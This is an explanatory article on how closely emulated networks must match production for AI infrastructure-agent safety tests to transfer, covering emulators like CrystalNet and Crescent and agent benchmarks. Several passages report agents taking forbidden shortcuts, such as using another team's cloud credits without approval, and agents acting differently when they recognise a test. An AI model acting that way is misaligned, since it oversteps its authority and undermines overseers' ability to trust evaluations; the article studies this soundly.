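# How faithful emulated infrastructure must be for agent safety evaluations to transfer

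## Testing AI agents on copies of real infrastructure

An infrastructure agent is a language model that operates computer systems such as networks, servers and cloud services. It reads the state of a system, issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Researchers and companies mostly test these agents on copies of the systems, because a wrong command on the real ones can cut off customers or destroy data. A test result is useful to an operator only if it transfers, meaning it also holds in production, the live systems that users depend on. Whether a result transfers depends on how the copy works and on what the tester wants to conclude.

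Language models in networking normally act as operators, adjusting configuration while other equipment moves the data in real time (Du and Chan, 2026, *Large Language Models in the Loop*). Their mistakes can still be serious, and *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) names misconfiguration as a major cause of internet outages. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, notes that few operators would let a language model configure production directly. It therefore places agents in emulated networks, where they type commands and see the results. The benchmark covers 3,840 runs over 480 tasks, more attempts than anyone would get on a live network. A copy also lets the tester restore the same starting state before each run, which isn't possible on a live network because traffic changes and engineers are working on it.

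Some evaluations run in live settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) classifies evaluations partly by whether the agent meets live users and services or works in a sandbox. Live testing is tolerable where the agent's errors do little harm. Errors on a router that carries a region's traffic can do serious harm, so the agent usually has to be tested on a copy first.

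### A router that needs maintenance

Network engineers separate the part of a network that decides routes from the part that moves packets along them. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) calls these the control plane and the forwarding plane. The forwarding plane, more often called the data plane, forwards, drops or alters packets on the control plane's instructions. An agent that changes routes acts on the control plane, but its changes affect customers through the data plane.

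Suppose an internet provider has two routers, R1 and R2, each connected to the same neighbouring network. R1 carries most of the traffic and needs a software update. An agent receives a ticket to take R1 out of service without cutting off traffic, a task engineers call draining the router.

The two networks exchange routes over sessions of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and inside each network a number called local preference ranks competing routes, highest first. Francois, Decraene and colleagues (2018), in *Graceful BGP Session Shutdown*, set out the standard procedure, which for this ticket comes to four steps:

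1. Tag the routes that R1 announces to the neighbour with a label for planned shutdown. The neighbour's routers then give those routes a low preference, provided that the neighbour has configured them in advance to do so.
2. Give a low preference (the recommended value is 0) to the routes that R1 receives from the neighbour.
3. Wait for convergence, the point at which both networks have settled on other paths.
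4. Shut down the session.

R1 keeps forwarding traffic during the wait. If the agent skips to the last step, packets are lost. Routers commonly pass on only the route they have selected as best, so the provider's other routers may not have received the route through R2, and they have nowhere to send the traffic until that route arrives. Routers can also have inconsistent routes for a short time and forward packets in a loop. The procedure does not address these loops, so even a correct drain may lose a few packets.

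A tester therefore has to define harm in advance. A workable definition here is that the agent shuts down the session while some destination still has no other route. The harm rate is then the share of runs in which the agent does that.

Maintenance is a fair choice of example. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) covers seven years of network incidents (events that disrupt a service or threaten to) inside Facebook's data centres. Maintenance failures caused 17% of these incidents, more than any other documented cause, though the cause of another 29% was undetermined. After a serious incident, engineers write a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions.

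Facebook (2021) describes a failure much like the router example, but across a whole company. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity took down every connection in the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command but failed because of a bug. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into addresses, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own BGP routes, as they were designed to do when a connection is unhealthy. The rest of the internet then could not find Facebook. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

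### Kinds of copy

A simulator uses a model to compute what a system would do, without running the system's software. Batfish, a widely used simulator, reads router configuration files and calculates which destinations each router could reach. An emulator runs the real software, such as a router maker's own firmware, on substitute hardware. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) rates emulation high on fidelity and low on scale, and hand-written models roughly the other way round. Emulators reproduce the ways one maker's devices depart from the standard or from other makers' devices, but they leave out the hardware that forwards packets.

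A digital twin is an emulated or simulated copy of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. According to do Amaral and Sofia (2026), in *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments*, a twin differs from an ordinary emulator because engineers calibrate it from measurements of the physical network and compare it with that network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin*, acknowledge that the industry has no unified definition, and they do not require live synchronisation for every use. A system can also be called a digital twin without running any router firmware. Auge and colleagues' own twin runs none, because it is built on Batfish and performance models, and emulation is only planned.

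A staging environment is a standing copy of a production system where engineers test changes before releasing them. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes a cyber range as a representation of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own traffic, web pages and email. People use ranges for training and security testing, and a range may mix real and virtual equipment. The cheapest arrangement has no network. The agent issues a command, and a second language model writes the reply that a router might have given.

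These names overlap because they describe different aspects of a copy. "Simulator" and "emulator" describe how the copy produces its behaviour, "digital twin" describes where its data comes from, and "staging" and "range" describe what people use it for. A staging environment can consist of emulators, for example. But the agent with the R1 ticket would encounter quite different conditions in a typical version of each.

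| Environment | What the agent sees when it drains R1 | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | Routes before and after the change, computed from configuration files | Usually the minutes in between, and any firmware quirk that the model lacks |
| Emulator | The real command line, real error messages, routes moving over to R2 | Forwarding hardware, and usually the full volume of customer traffic |
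| Digital twin | The current network, including, say, that R2's link is down for repair | Whatever its simulator or emulator lacks, and changes since the last update |
| Staging environment | The provider's own software and procedures, often on spare equipment | The neighbour's real routers, and full scale |
| Cyber range | A drain amid background traffic, and perhaps an attack | This provider's exact configuration, unless someone has rebuilt it |
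| Replies written by a language model | Plausible text after each command | Any actual routing |

Fidelity, how closely an environment matches production, only means something relative to a use, so these environments can't be ranked from worst to best in general. For example, do Amaral and Sofia built a twin of a small Wi-Fi network and compared the round-trip delays. The median was 22.3 milliseconds on the physical network and 22.7 on the twin. The 95th percentile, the delay that only the slowest twentieth of packets exceed, was 232.6 milliseconds on the physical network and 26.8 on the twin. They measured the two in different weeks, so part of the gap may come from changes in the network itself. An agent that checks a drain by sending probes and treats any reply slower than 100 milliseconds as a fault would rarely see a false alarm on this twin, but on the real network it would see one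 for at least one in twenty probes. The same twin would be adequate for an agent that only looks at the median.

*Automated Discovery for Emulytics* (2020) describes a deliberately simple emulation of a conference network. It suggests that running the real devices' operating systems might add nothing for someone who only wants to study a firewall, but warns that claims about the real network would need a more rigorous check that the emulation matches it.

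### What a test can establish

Testers draw at least four kinds of safety conclusion from such environments, and they differ a great deal in how much fidelity they need.

The least demanding claim is that a failure can happen. Suppose an agent in an emulator lowers the preferences on R1 and shuts the session ten seconds later, before R2's route has spread. One run is enough to show that this agent can make this mistake, provided the emulator correctly reproduced a situation that could also occur in production. If the emulator had wrongly reported that the routes had converged, the failure would be attributable to the emulator. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which changes the conditions under which terminal agents work, separately scores whether a condition could arise in practice and how faithfully the test reproduces it.

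A test can show that one agent is safer than another only if the environment's errors affect both agents equally, or at least don't change their ranking. For example, one agent might wait a fixed two minutes before it shuts the session, while another keeps reading the routing table until it stops changing. In an emulator with a few hundred routes, routing converges in seconds and the two agents look equally safe. In production, with a full internet routing table, convergence might take longer than two minutes, and the first agent would cut people off. If the emulator also had a bug in its routing-table display, the second, more careful agent would do worse in the test.

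A harm rate needs more than the right order. Write *p(c)* for the share of production drains that take place under condition *c*, and *h(c)* for the chance that the agent does harm under that condition. The production harm rate is the sum over all conditions:

*H = Σ p(c) · h(c)*

The environment has to reproduce the harm rate *h(c)* under each condition, and the tester has to weight the conditions by how often they occur in production. Suppose the agent does harm in 0.1% of drains when R2 is healthy and in 40% when R2's link is already down. A test suite that splits its runs evenly between the two reports a harm rate of about 20%. If R2's link is down for one production drain in 200, the true rate is about 0.3%, so the suite overstates it by a factor of nearly 70 even if the emulator was flawless in every run.

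*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports several of these kinds of result. Ten models were given seven operational tasks in a terminal, such as staying within a cloud budget or finishing a staged deployment, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, which shows that it can happen. Two models account for 66.3% of the cases. They took the shortcut in roughly 17% of their runs, against about 2% for the other eight, and a gap that large would remain even with considerable error in the environment. The 5.1% is less robust because it averages over eight versions of each task in equal numbers, and the version that blocked the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. A larger share of blocked versions would have raised the overall rate. The 5.1%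 therefore applies only to that benchmark, since nobody knows how often real cloud work blocks the official procedure.

The conclusion that harm does not occur is the hardest to support. When an agent gets through *n* independent runs without harm, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. After 1,680 clean drains that is 0.18%, so a provider that drains routers 10,000 times a year could still expect up to about 18 harmful drains a year. This bound covers only conditions like those in the test, whereas the conclusion holds only if *h(c)* is zero for every condition that can arise in production, including those nobody listed. Facebook regularly ran drills in which it took whole regions offline, but by its own account it had never simulated the loss of the backbone. A copy of its network with a correctly working audit tool would have shown the tool stopping the command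 that took the backbone down.

Formal verification partly solves the problem of unlisted conditions. An emulator tests one concrete set of conditions at a time, whereas a mathematical model, as *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) points out, can cover all routing inputs and link failures together. A verifier could therefore prove that no single link failure would isolate a customer once R1 is gone. But the proof is only as reliable as the model, and the same paper notes that Batfish's maintainers have spent a decade adding vendor support and tracking down undocumented behaviour in router software. The proof also covers only one configuration change, and the agent may later make a different one.

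### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent might cut off R1's customers because it does not know that it has to wait for convergence. It might also know this and shut the session anyway because the maintenance window closes in three minutes. The outage looks the same to customers in both cases, but a tester has to distinguish them because more training in networking might fix the first problem and not the second.

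Researchers distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). In a capability test, the agent tries its best at a stated task. In a propensity test, a safe and a harmful route should both lead to the goal, so that the agent's choice shows what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the agent stand-in tools that only simulate dangerous abilities, then adds pressure to see whether it chooses to use them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds several faults in existing propensity tests. Some don't ensure that the agent is able to take the safe route, so they confuse propensity with capability. The tests also often ask a model what it would do instead of putting it in a situation where its actions have consequences.

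Capability and propensity tests need different kinds of realism. A capability test needs accurate mechanics, including the firmware's real syntax, error messages and convergence times. It hardly matters whether the agent can tell that R1 is a container on a laptop, as long as it still tries. A propensity test depends on what the agent believes its situation is. If it recognises the test (researchers call this evaluation awareness), it may wait for convergence because it expects someone to grade the run, or skip the wait because no customer exists to lose service. Agents can also wrongly treat real systems as part of a test, as happened in 2026.

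A propensity test can therefore sometimes use fairly crude emulation. The budget and quota tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues run on prepared files, logs and small local services, which are enough to make an agent choose between asking for approval and taking another team's credits. The R1 ticket needs a more faithful copy. The tester can supply a convincing ticket, a clock and an impatient message from a manager, but if the routes in the copy never change, an agent that checks them will learn that waiting achieves nothing. If it then shuts the session early, the tester cannot tell whether the deadline or the broken copy was the reason.

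## How network emulators copy production and where they differ from it

Network operators were rehearsing changes on copies of their networks before anyone tested agents on them. Microsoft presented one of the best-known copies, an emulator called CrystalNet, in 2017. It builds a copy in roughly six steps, and later emulators follow much the same plan:

1. Choose the production devices to copy, and look up the links between them.
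2. Start each device's own firmware in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, or in a container, which is lighter because it shares the host's operating system.
3. Connect the devices with virtual links. Devices on the same server share a virtual cable, and devices on different servers exchange packets through a tunnel.
4. Load the configuration files from production.
5. At the edge of the copy, replace each outside neighbour with a stand-in that announces routes recorded from production.
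6. Wait for convergence, then make the planned change with the usual commands and tools.

A production configuration rarely loads in an emulator unchanged. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs an emulator called Crescent that has to edit the configuration first (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024). It renames interfaces, removes some security commands that would stop a routing protocol from starting, and lowers the maximum packet size because the servers' default is smaller than production's. An agent that compares an emulated router with the operator's documentation would find a packet size that looks wrong, and it might break a working link by correcting it.

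The larger difference is in the data plane, where software on ordinary processors replaces the dedicated forwarding chips. Microsoft built CrystalNet to reproduce the control plane accurately, not production's throughput or delay. Engineers can therefore use it to check whether every destination has a route through R2 before R1's session closes, but not whether R2 has the capacity for R1's traffic.

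### Where the copy ends

Running router software takes a lot of memory and money. Each image in ByteDance's inventory needs 1 to 16 GB of memory, and *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) puts the price of emulating a single data centre with CrystalNet at $100 an hour. Microsoft therefore emulated only the devices that a change could affect, and used stand-ins for devices beyond a fixed boundary.

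A stand-in does not react to changes inside the copy. Suppose the boundary runs just outside R1 and R2. When the agent withdraws R1's routes, the neighbour's real routers would choose new paths and might announce different routes in reply, but the stand-in keeps announcing the recorded ones. A boundary is safe only if no change inside the copy would cause the real outside routers to send different routes back into it.

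CrystalNet's argument that safe boundaries exist rests on how BGP prevents loops. Every network that runs BGP has a number. Each route carries a list of the numbers of the networks it has passed through, called the AS path, and a router normally rejects a route that already contains its own number. Large data centres often arrange their switches in layers and give groups of switches their own numbers. In outline, the tester copies the devices being changed and every layer above them. An announcement that leaves this copy and comes back then carries the number of the switches it left through, and they reject it, so it makes no difference that the stand-ins never reply.

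The argument fails where routers delete or rewrite AS paths. Gao and colleagues point out that Microsoft acknowledged in its paper that its assumptions about routing policy would not hold everywhere, and they don't hold at ByteDance. Gao and colleagues reviewed three years of incidents there, roughly a hundred, about a third of which came from network changes. Rewritten or deleted AS paths played a part in 15%. Incidents that spanned data centres made up 55%, and catching those can require devices in a second data centre, whereas CrystalNet's procedure mostly adds devices higher up. Allowing for the overlap, the procedure could have missed about 60%, which would leave its coverage, the share of past incidents that the copy can reproduce, at around 40%.

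They worked this out by comparing the procedure with the incident records, without running CrystalNet, and the percentages may rest on only a few dozen cases. Microsoft's boundary may well have been safe for its own data centres, but anyone who uses it for a different network has to check that network's routing policies first.

ByteDance gave up looking for a tight boundary. Its emulator, Crescent, always includes every core device (the wide-area network that joins the data centres and the top layer of switches in each one). Over 90% of the incidents caused by changes began on these devices, although they receive only a little over half of the changes. Their configurations are complicated and differ from region to region. Below the core, scripts generate the configurations from templates, so switches at the same level behave alike. Crescent therefore samples one device from each maker at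 each level of a single plane (one of several parallel sets of switches).

Crescent's copy of ByteDance's network has thousands of devices but is less than 2% of the network's size. It takes about an hour to start, so the company keeps copies running and attaches the devices for each new change in about two minutes. In one example, the change involved eight similar switches from two makers. Crescent emulated two of them, plus seven connecting devices instead of 24.

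Sampling works only if the devices are alike. Tencent's wide-area network also consists of parallel planes, and *MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade in which engineers isolated one plane at a time by withdrawing routes router by router. The procedure worked on the first three planes but caused packet loss on the fourth, where a configuration error had left one router forwarding by ordinary BGP while the others used preset tunnels. An agent tested on only one of the first three planes would have looked safe. Crescent would probably have included the misconfigured router, because it belongs to the core. The same kind of drift could still occur among the switches that Crescent samples, so ByteDance runs a separate check for configurations that depart from their template.

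### Vendor-specific behaviour

The main reason to use real firmware is that router makers implement the same protocol differently. At ByteDance, these differences, known as vendor-specific behaviour, contributed to 30% of the incidents caused by changes.

One of those incidents began with a routine adjustment to an AS path. Engineers often lengthen a path by adding a number to the front, since routers prefer shorter paths and will then use the route less. Suppose that ByteDance's wide-area network has the number 300 and a data centre has the number 100. A route from the data centre arrives with the path "100", and an engineer's change turns it into "300 100". The engineer has used the wide-area network's own number, and three things follow:

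1. The changed router sends the route to a route reflector, a router that redistributes routes inside one network.
2. The reflector's maker checks for loops only on routes that arrive from other networks. This route came from inside, so the reflector accepts it and passes it on.
3. The remaining routers come from a maker that checks inside routes as well. They find their own number in the path, conclude that the route has looped, and drop it.

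A simulator that applies one loop rule to every router will be wrong about one of the two makers. With the lenient rule, it predicts that the route reaches every router and passes the change as safe. With the strict rule, it predicts a failure, but at the reflector, which actually worked. A simulator could model each maker separately, but only if somebody already knows about the difference, and most such differences are poorly documented. An emulator runs both makers' code, so nobody has to know about the difference beforehand. It must still include the right devices, which here are the changed router, the reflector and at least one other router on the wide-area network. A test that sends packets from end to end also needs the data centres on both sides.

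In another ByteDance incident, an operator drained a switch by disabling a group of BGP neighbours, and later re-enabled it. On this vendor's devices, disabling a group also deletes the configuration lines that assign neighbours to it, and enabling the group doesn't restore them. One neighbour came back without the group's policy of lengthening AS paths, so its route looked shorter than the others and all the traffic moved onto a single link and congested it. An agent that did the same would see the session come back up and might close the ticket. Crescent carries no customer traffic, so it cannot show the congestion, but it can catch the cause because it compares forwarding tables before and after a change and flags any destination that has lost some of its parallel paths.

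The R1 ticket could go wrong in a similar way. BGP labels a planned shutdown using a field called the community, and Ye and colleagues found that some makers' routers send communities to neighbours by default while others strip them. This difference potentially affected 64% of devices on Alibaba's wide-area network. If R1 strips communities by default and nobody has changed that setting, the neighbour never receives the label and keeps sending traffic to R1 until the session closes. In a simulator that assumes the label gets through, the same commands drain R1's traffic before the session closes.

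Running real firmware doesn't remove every discrepancy, because the images are black boxes with undocumented limits. On one image in Crescent, a process that discovers neighbouring devices began to crash when the container had too many ports. Routing continued normally, and nobody noticed until the crash logs had filled the server's memory. An agent that encountered this fault might spend its run diagnosing a problem that no production router has.

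### Cheaper ways to run real firmware

In 2020, Ye and colleagues wrote that Alibaba still needed a simulator partly because it was hard to get virtual firmware from every maker for every device model in its network. By 2025, all major router makers offered virtual firmware, mostly in containers, according to *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Krentsel and colleagues work at Google, where earlier attempts to use the simulator Batfish had failed. When they ran Batfish on 1,500 production configurations in 2025, it could not fully parse any of them, because they all used features that its model doesn't support.

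Model-free verification replaces formal verification's hand-written model of router behavior with emulated routers. These run the real configurations until the routes settle. The software then extracts the forwarding tables and passes them to Batfish's checking engine, which can still examine every possible packet, as in formal verification.

One of their first experiments had three routers in a row. Batfish's model predicted that packets from the middle router to the first would be lost, but the emulated routers, which ran the manufacturer's software, could all reach one another. Batfish had ignored an interface's address because the line that set it came before the line that made the port a routed one. The real software accepts the lines in either order. In an agent test, this false alarm would have been counted as an outage caused by the agent.

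Emulation tests only the conditions that someone sets up, so network models remain better for checking every combination of failed links. Even under one set of conditions, the routes a network settles on sometimes depend on which message arrives first, and a single run then produces only one of the possible outcomes.

Emulators are also getting faster and using less memory. *REAL* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs unmodified router containers on a lightweight simulated data plane. It schedules the containers to make better use of the processor's cache, and it lets the network settle one part at a time to reduce peak memory use. It emulated 1,000 devices four times faster than the best simulator in the comparison. This weakens the old trade-off between a simulator's speed and an emulator's fidelity, at least for questions about which routes the network settles on. REAL looks less suitable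 for studying how routes change before then, because its scheduler influences when each router runs.

| Emulator | What it copies | Reported scale | Resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrystalNet, Microsoft | The part of a data centre network inside a fixed boundary | Thousands of devices | About $100 an hour for one data centre |
| Crescent, ByteDance | All core devices and a sample of the rest | Thousands of devices | 4 servers, each with 128 cores and 500 GB of memory |
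| Krentsel and colleagues, Google | Control plane, with checks on the resulting forwarding tables | 1,000 devices | A cluster of 17 machines |
| Xia and colleagues | Control plane, over a simulated data plane | 4,500 devices | 4 commodity servers |

### Timing and load

Emulated routers take turns on shared processors, whereas each production router has its own. While an emulated router waits for its turn, it neither forwards packets nor responds to neighbouring routers. At 10 gigabits per second, a full-sized 1,500-byte packet occupies a link for 1.2 microseconds, so a router that waits 5 milliseconds for the processor falls more than 4,000 packets behind. The delay an agent then measures comes from the test server, and the agent's maximum throughput depends on how fast that server copies packets.

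Mininet-HiFi, a research emulator from 2012, was meant to detect when the server running the emulation had fallen behind. It limited each virtual host's processor time and link speed, and it recorded when packets left each virtual link. The experimenter could then compare the gaps between packets with those a real link of that speed would have produced. If they differed too much, the run was invalid, and the experimenter had to use a bigger server or a slower network. An agent evaluation could adopt the same rule and discard invalid runs before anyone looks at what the agent did.

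Load also affects convergence, which the agent with the R1 ticket has to wait for. In Crescent, drains converged within about ten seconds. Gao and colleagues tried several ways of assigning devices to servers and were surprised to find that drains converged fastest with random assignment. A drain mostly affects devices in one data centre, and random assignment spreads those devices across all the servers. ByteDance's preferred assignment keeps them on one server, which becomes the bottleneck, but ByteDance prefers it because the whole copy starts as much as 20 times faster. Convergence time in the copy therefore depends partly on how devices are assigned to servers, a choice that doesn't exist in production.

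The number of routes also affects how long a copy takes to settle. Krentsel and colleagues copied a 30-router portion of Google's network and injected millions of recorded routes from each neighbour. The copy took about three minutes to settle. That figure includes loading the routes, so it isn't directly comparable with Crescent's ten seconds for a drain. Still, if an agent waits 15 seconds and succeeds every time in one copy, a tester has little reason to expect the same in another, let alone in production.

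Some faults appear only when the copy carries production's traffic. Tencent's emulator, MirrorNet, includes both the traffic and the central controller that assigns it to paths. In one incident described by Miao and colleagues, a link dropped from 1,000 to 500 gigabits per second while carrying 600, and the controller did not reroute the excess 100, which was lost. Engineers could not find the reason on the live network, so they used MirrorNet to rebuild the network's state from just before the failure and introduced the same fault. They traced the loss to a bug in the controller's algorithm, which had calculated that no other link had room when spare capacity existed. An emulator without traffic would have shown healthy routes throughout the incident. The extra fidelity requires a lot of data, since the changing state of Tencent's network can come to about 1,300 GB a day before MirrorNet's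 storage method reduces it.

### Comparing a copy with the live network

Running the real firmware makes a copy plausible, but it doesn't show how closely the copy matches production. ByteDance had not measured this for Crescent by 2024. Gao and colleagues planned to compare Crescent's forwarding tables with those in production, and noted that the production tables keep changing as links fail and recover.

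Alibaba has done this kind of comparison for years with Hoyan, a simulator, though the method would suit an emulator equally well. Hoyan computes the routes each router should have and compares them with the routes on production routers. Its accuracy for a block of addresses is the share of computed routes that match. Ye and colleagues report that half of the address blocks initially had an accuracy of 50% or lower. Six months later, after engineers had found several vendor-specific behaviours and corrected how the model handled them, 95% of the blocks had reached 100%.

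Finding the cause of a mismatch takes care because the error often appears far from its source. Suppose a router strips communities in production but keeps them in the model. The model's routes for that router are still correct, so the first visible mismatch is at the next router. Hoyan therefore compares every route attribute, and the update messages between routers, until it finds the first disagreement.

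The 95% figure is limited evidence for an agent evaluation because Alibaba corrects the model for cases that occur in its production network. An agent may try a command that no Alibaba engineer has used there, and nobody has checked the model against production for that command. Gao and colleagues make a related objection, that many of the behaviours behind ByteDance's incidents had never appeared in production before. The score also describes the network in its current state, while a test is meant to show what the network will do after a change.

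A mismatch between the copy and production can also come from errors in the record of production. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classifies the accuracy problems that Alibaba found over about six months. More than half came from monitoring data that had missing routes, a topology that disagreed with the live network, or wrong traffic counts. Vendor-specific behaviour accounted for less than 6%, though the team still identified 16 new cases of it. Even when monitoring works, it can miss routes, because a router normally reports only its best route for a destination and may be using several. Alibaba finds some of the missing routes by querying live routers, but only for selected addresses, since listing all routes would put too much load on production. To estimate environment error, the part of a wrong prediction that comes from the copy, a tester has to check the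 record of production as carefully as the copy.

A paired experiment proposed by do Amaral and Sofia compares delay and packet loss on the twin and on the physical network. The tester synchronises the clocks, runs the same measurements on both, and matches the runs in time, so that a busy week on one side isn't mistaken for a fault in the other. The tester also decides beforehand which runs to exclude, so that awkward results can't be dropped later, and calibrates the twin on one set of data but judges it on another. The comparison covers whole distributions instead of averages.

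The last two rules help explain the result for their own Wi-Fi twin, which matched the physical network's median delay but was far off on the delays of its slowest packets. They had set the twin's delay in each direction to half the median round trip measured on the testbed, so a close match on the median was nearly guaranteed and is weak evidence of fidelity. The slowest packets were the real test because the calibration had not used them.

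They also found an error caused purely by the tools. The Linux component that caps a link's speed issues tokens, and in their containers ordinary full-sized packets could use up the tokens before leaving. Throughput then fell far below the cap they had set. An agent asked to diagnose a slow link in this twin could correctly report a fault that does not exist on the physical network.

### What success counts leave out

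Operators usually defend their copies by counting the problems the copies caught. Microsoft credited CrystalNet with exposing more than 50 bugs. This count proves that the copy is useful, but it doesn't include the bugs the copy missed. With 50 bugs caught, the copy would have found about 91% of the total if five others had reached production, and 20% if 200 had.

The kind of bug an emulator catches also matters. According to Gao and colleagues' slides, typos are the errors Crescent catches most often. A fairly crude copy of a network can catch typos, so catching many of them is weak evidence that Crescent would also catch a vendor's unusual handling of AS paths.

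A count is stronger evidence if it starts from all the problems that occurred. *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* (2026) reports such a count for *MirSwitch*, a switch emulator that combines separate emulators for different parts of the device. Operators used it to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in a year, or all but about five. But troubleshooting starts after someone has noticed a problem and knows what to reproduce, while a safety test has to reveal the problem beforehand, when nobody knows which details matter.

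Incident rates are a closer measure of an emulator's fidelity because they include problems the emulator missed. ByteDance's incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after it introduced Crescent, and fell further once it made the emulator compulsory for critical changes. At Alibaba, which uses Hoyan, the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5%. Growth in other causes could also lower that share, but they would have had to grow about 24-fold to produce this drop on their own. Neither company had a comparable network without the tool, so better training or automation may explain some of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining 5% to mistakes outside Hoyan's scope, such as errors in the maximum packet size, a setting that Crescent overwrites before a test begins.

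Both companies' records also concern changes that human engineers planned and reviewed. An agent may make different mistakes, so a copy that caught most of the engineers' errors could catch a smaller share of the agent's. Alibaba already has a procedure that could measure this. After a change goes live, its operators run Hoyan on the updated network and compare the predicted routes with the real ones, quickly enough to undo the change if the two differ. An operator that did the same for an agent's changes would have a record of every wrong prediction, including cases where the copy had shown no problem.

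## Test environments built for operations agents

Researchers mostly score agents in environments far smaller than the copies that ByteDance and Alibaba run. Many contain a handful of routers or one demonstration web shop. But a program can set up a task, break something, let an agent work and grade the result thousands of times without an engineer. The grading program also determines what counts as harm, and most of these environments check only whether the agent finished the task.

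### Network operations

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks for three kinds of network work, each on a different kind of network copy. The data-centre task represents racks, switches, ports and other equipment as a graph of 5,493 nodes and 6,424 links, and runs no network software. The agent receives a request, such as adding a switch to every chassis and reporting the new total capacity, and writes a Python function to carry it out. The benchmark runs the function on the graph and compares the result with that of a reference program. An automatic safety checker then verifies that every node in the changed graph has a permitted type, sits inside the right kind of parent (a port inside a switch, for example) and has at least one connection, and that every port has a capacity.

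These rules define a valid inventory, so the checker finds only harm that would be visible in an inventory. The R1 ticket would amount to deleting a node. The graph doesn't represent BGP sessions or the passage of time, so an agent that drains R1 carefully and one that just switches it off would produce the same graph. The checker could still catch a bandwidth shortfall that an emulator without traffic would miss, because it can reject a change that leaves the remaining equipment below a required minimum.

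An agent can also be wrong but safe, as when it miscounts the ports in a rack but leaves the graph valid. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on tasks of one difficulty and found that correctness dropped sharply at other difficulties, while safety scores were more stable. They suggest that safety constraints transfer more readily than the skill of solving the task, but some of the difference may come from wrong answers that didn't change the graph.

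The routing task runs in Mininet, an emulator that uses Linux's own networking code and that Mininet-HiFi extends. One router connects two to four small subnets. The benchmark breaks the network, for instance by turning off packet forwarding or removing an interface's address. The agent sees which machines can still reach which, and sends one Linux command at a time until all of them can reach each other.

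The remaining task uses Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts containers across a group of servers. Google's demonstration web shop runs on it as 11 services, and 13 policies control which services each one may contact. The agent sees a list of connections that are wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed.

In these two repair tasks, the benchmark scores safety after every command. Each configuration change should improve the network without causing a new fault, and the agent loses marks for a change that doesn't solve the problem. Checking at every step catches damage that the agent later repairs. But the rule penalises useless changes much like dangerous ones, and it suits single-command fixes better than staged procedures. In a drain, the agent first labels R1's routes and lowers their preference. Neither change completes the ticket, so the rule, read literally, would penalise the careful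 agent. The drain ticket also can't run in these tasks, because their network has only one router and the ticket involves both R1 and R2.

The five agents in the study used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024, so their average of 24% correct is a poor guide to what newer models would score. The finding about sample size remains more useful. Two of the agents had similar rates of correctness and safety on 150 Kubernetes tasks, but one was noticeably less safe than the other when tested on 2,000.

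*NetConfArena* comes closer to a provider's network because it runs router makers' own software in GNS3, an open-source emulation platform. The agent has 20 turns, during which it can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait or submit. After it submits, hidden tests run diagnostic commands on the devices and compare the output with fixed conditions, such as which neighbour a route should use. Across eight setups, the share of tasks passed ranged from 4.6% for Qwen3-8B to 85.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with thinking mode off.

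With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 73.8%, and it submitted without configuring anything in 7.9% of its runs. Manual inspection linked these early submissions to the interface, which accepts only one action per turn. The model sometimes sent several, received an error, and then submitted. An operator whose interface accepts several actions per turn might never see this failure.

The hidden tests mostly check what the ticket asks for. They look for unwanted effects only where the ticket explicitly forbids them, and *NetConfArena* acknowledges that an agent could pass while leaking routes or breaking connections elsewhere. The tests also examine only the final state. In a 19-turn run reproduced in an appendix, the agent had to stop a router called Eason from reaching a block of addresses. It put the rule in the wrong place, which left another router, Aria, with no route to those addresses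 and overwrote a rule the agent had installed earlier. The agent waited 30 seconds, noticed the mistake and undid it. On a live network, customers behind Aria could have lost service in the meantime, but the run passed every test and so scores the same as one without the mistake.

An agent could carry out the whole R1 drain in this environment, including the wait. But if it shut down the session early, R2's routes would probably have spread by the time the tests ran, so the lost packets would not affect the score. To catch this, a tester would need to add a check that every destination has another route at the moment of shutdown.

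A more general checker compares the whole network before and after a change and reports any unintended difference. Auge and colleagues built agents that do this on their digital twin, writing a new test plan for each change. On synthetic changes and reconstructed incidents from a large internet provider, the agents detected all the errors, taking six to seven minutes per change. A person still approves each change. This comparison could find the leaked routes that NetConfArena's tests may miss, but it would also miss packets lost during the change, because it compares only the settled states before and after.

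### Cloud services

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running, including finding and repairing failures. Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, run a working application, introduce a fault and let an agent investigate. AIOpsLab has 48 tasks and gives separate scores for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a failure.

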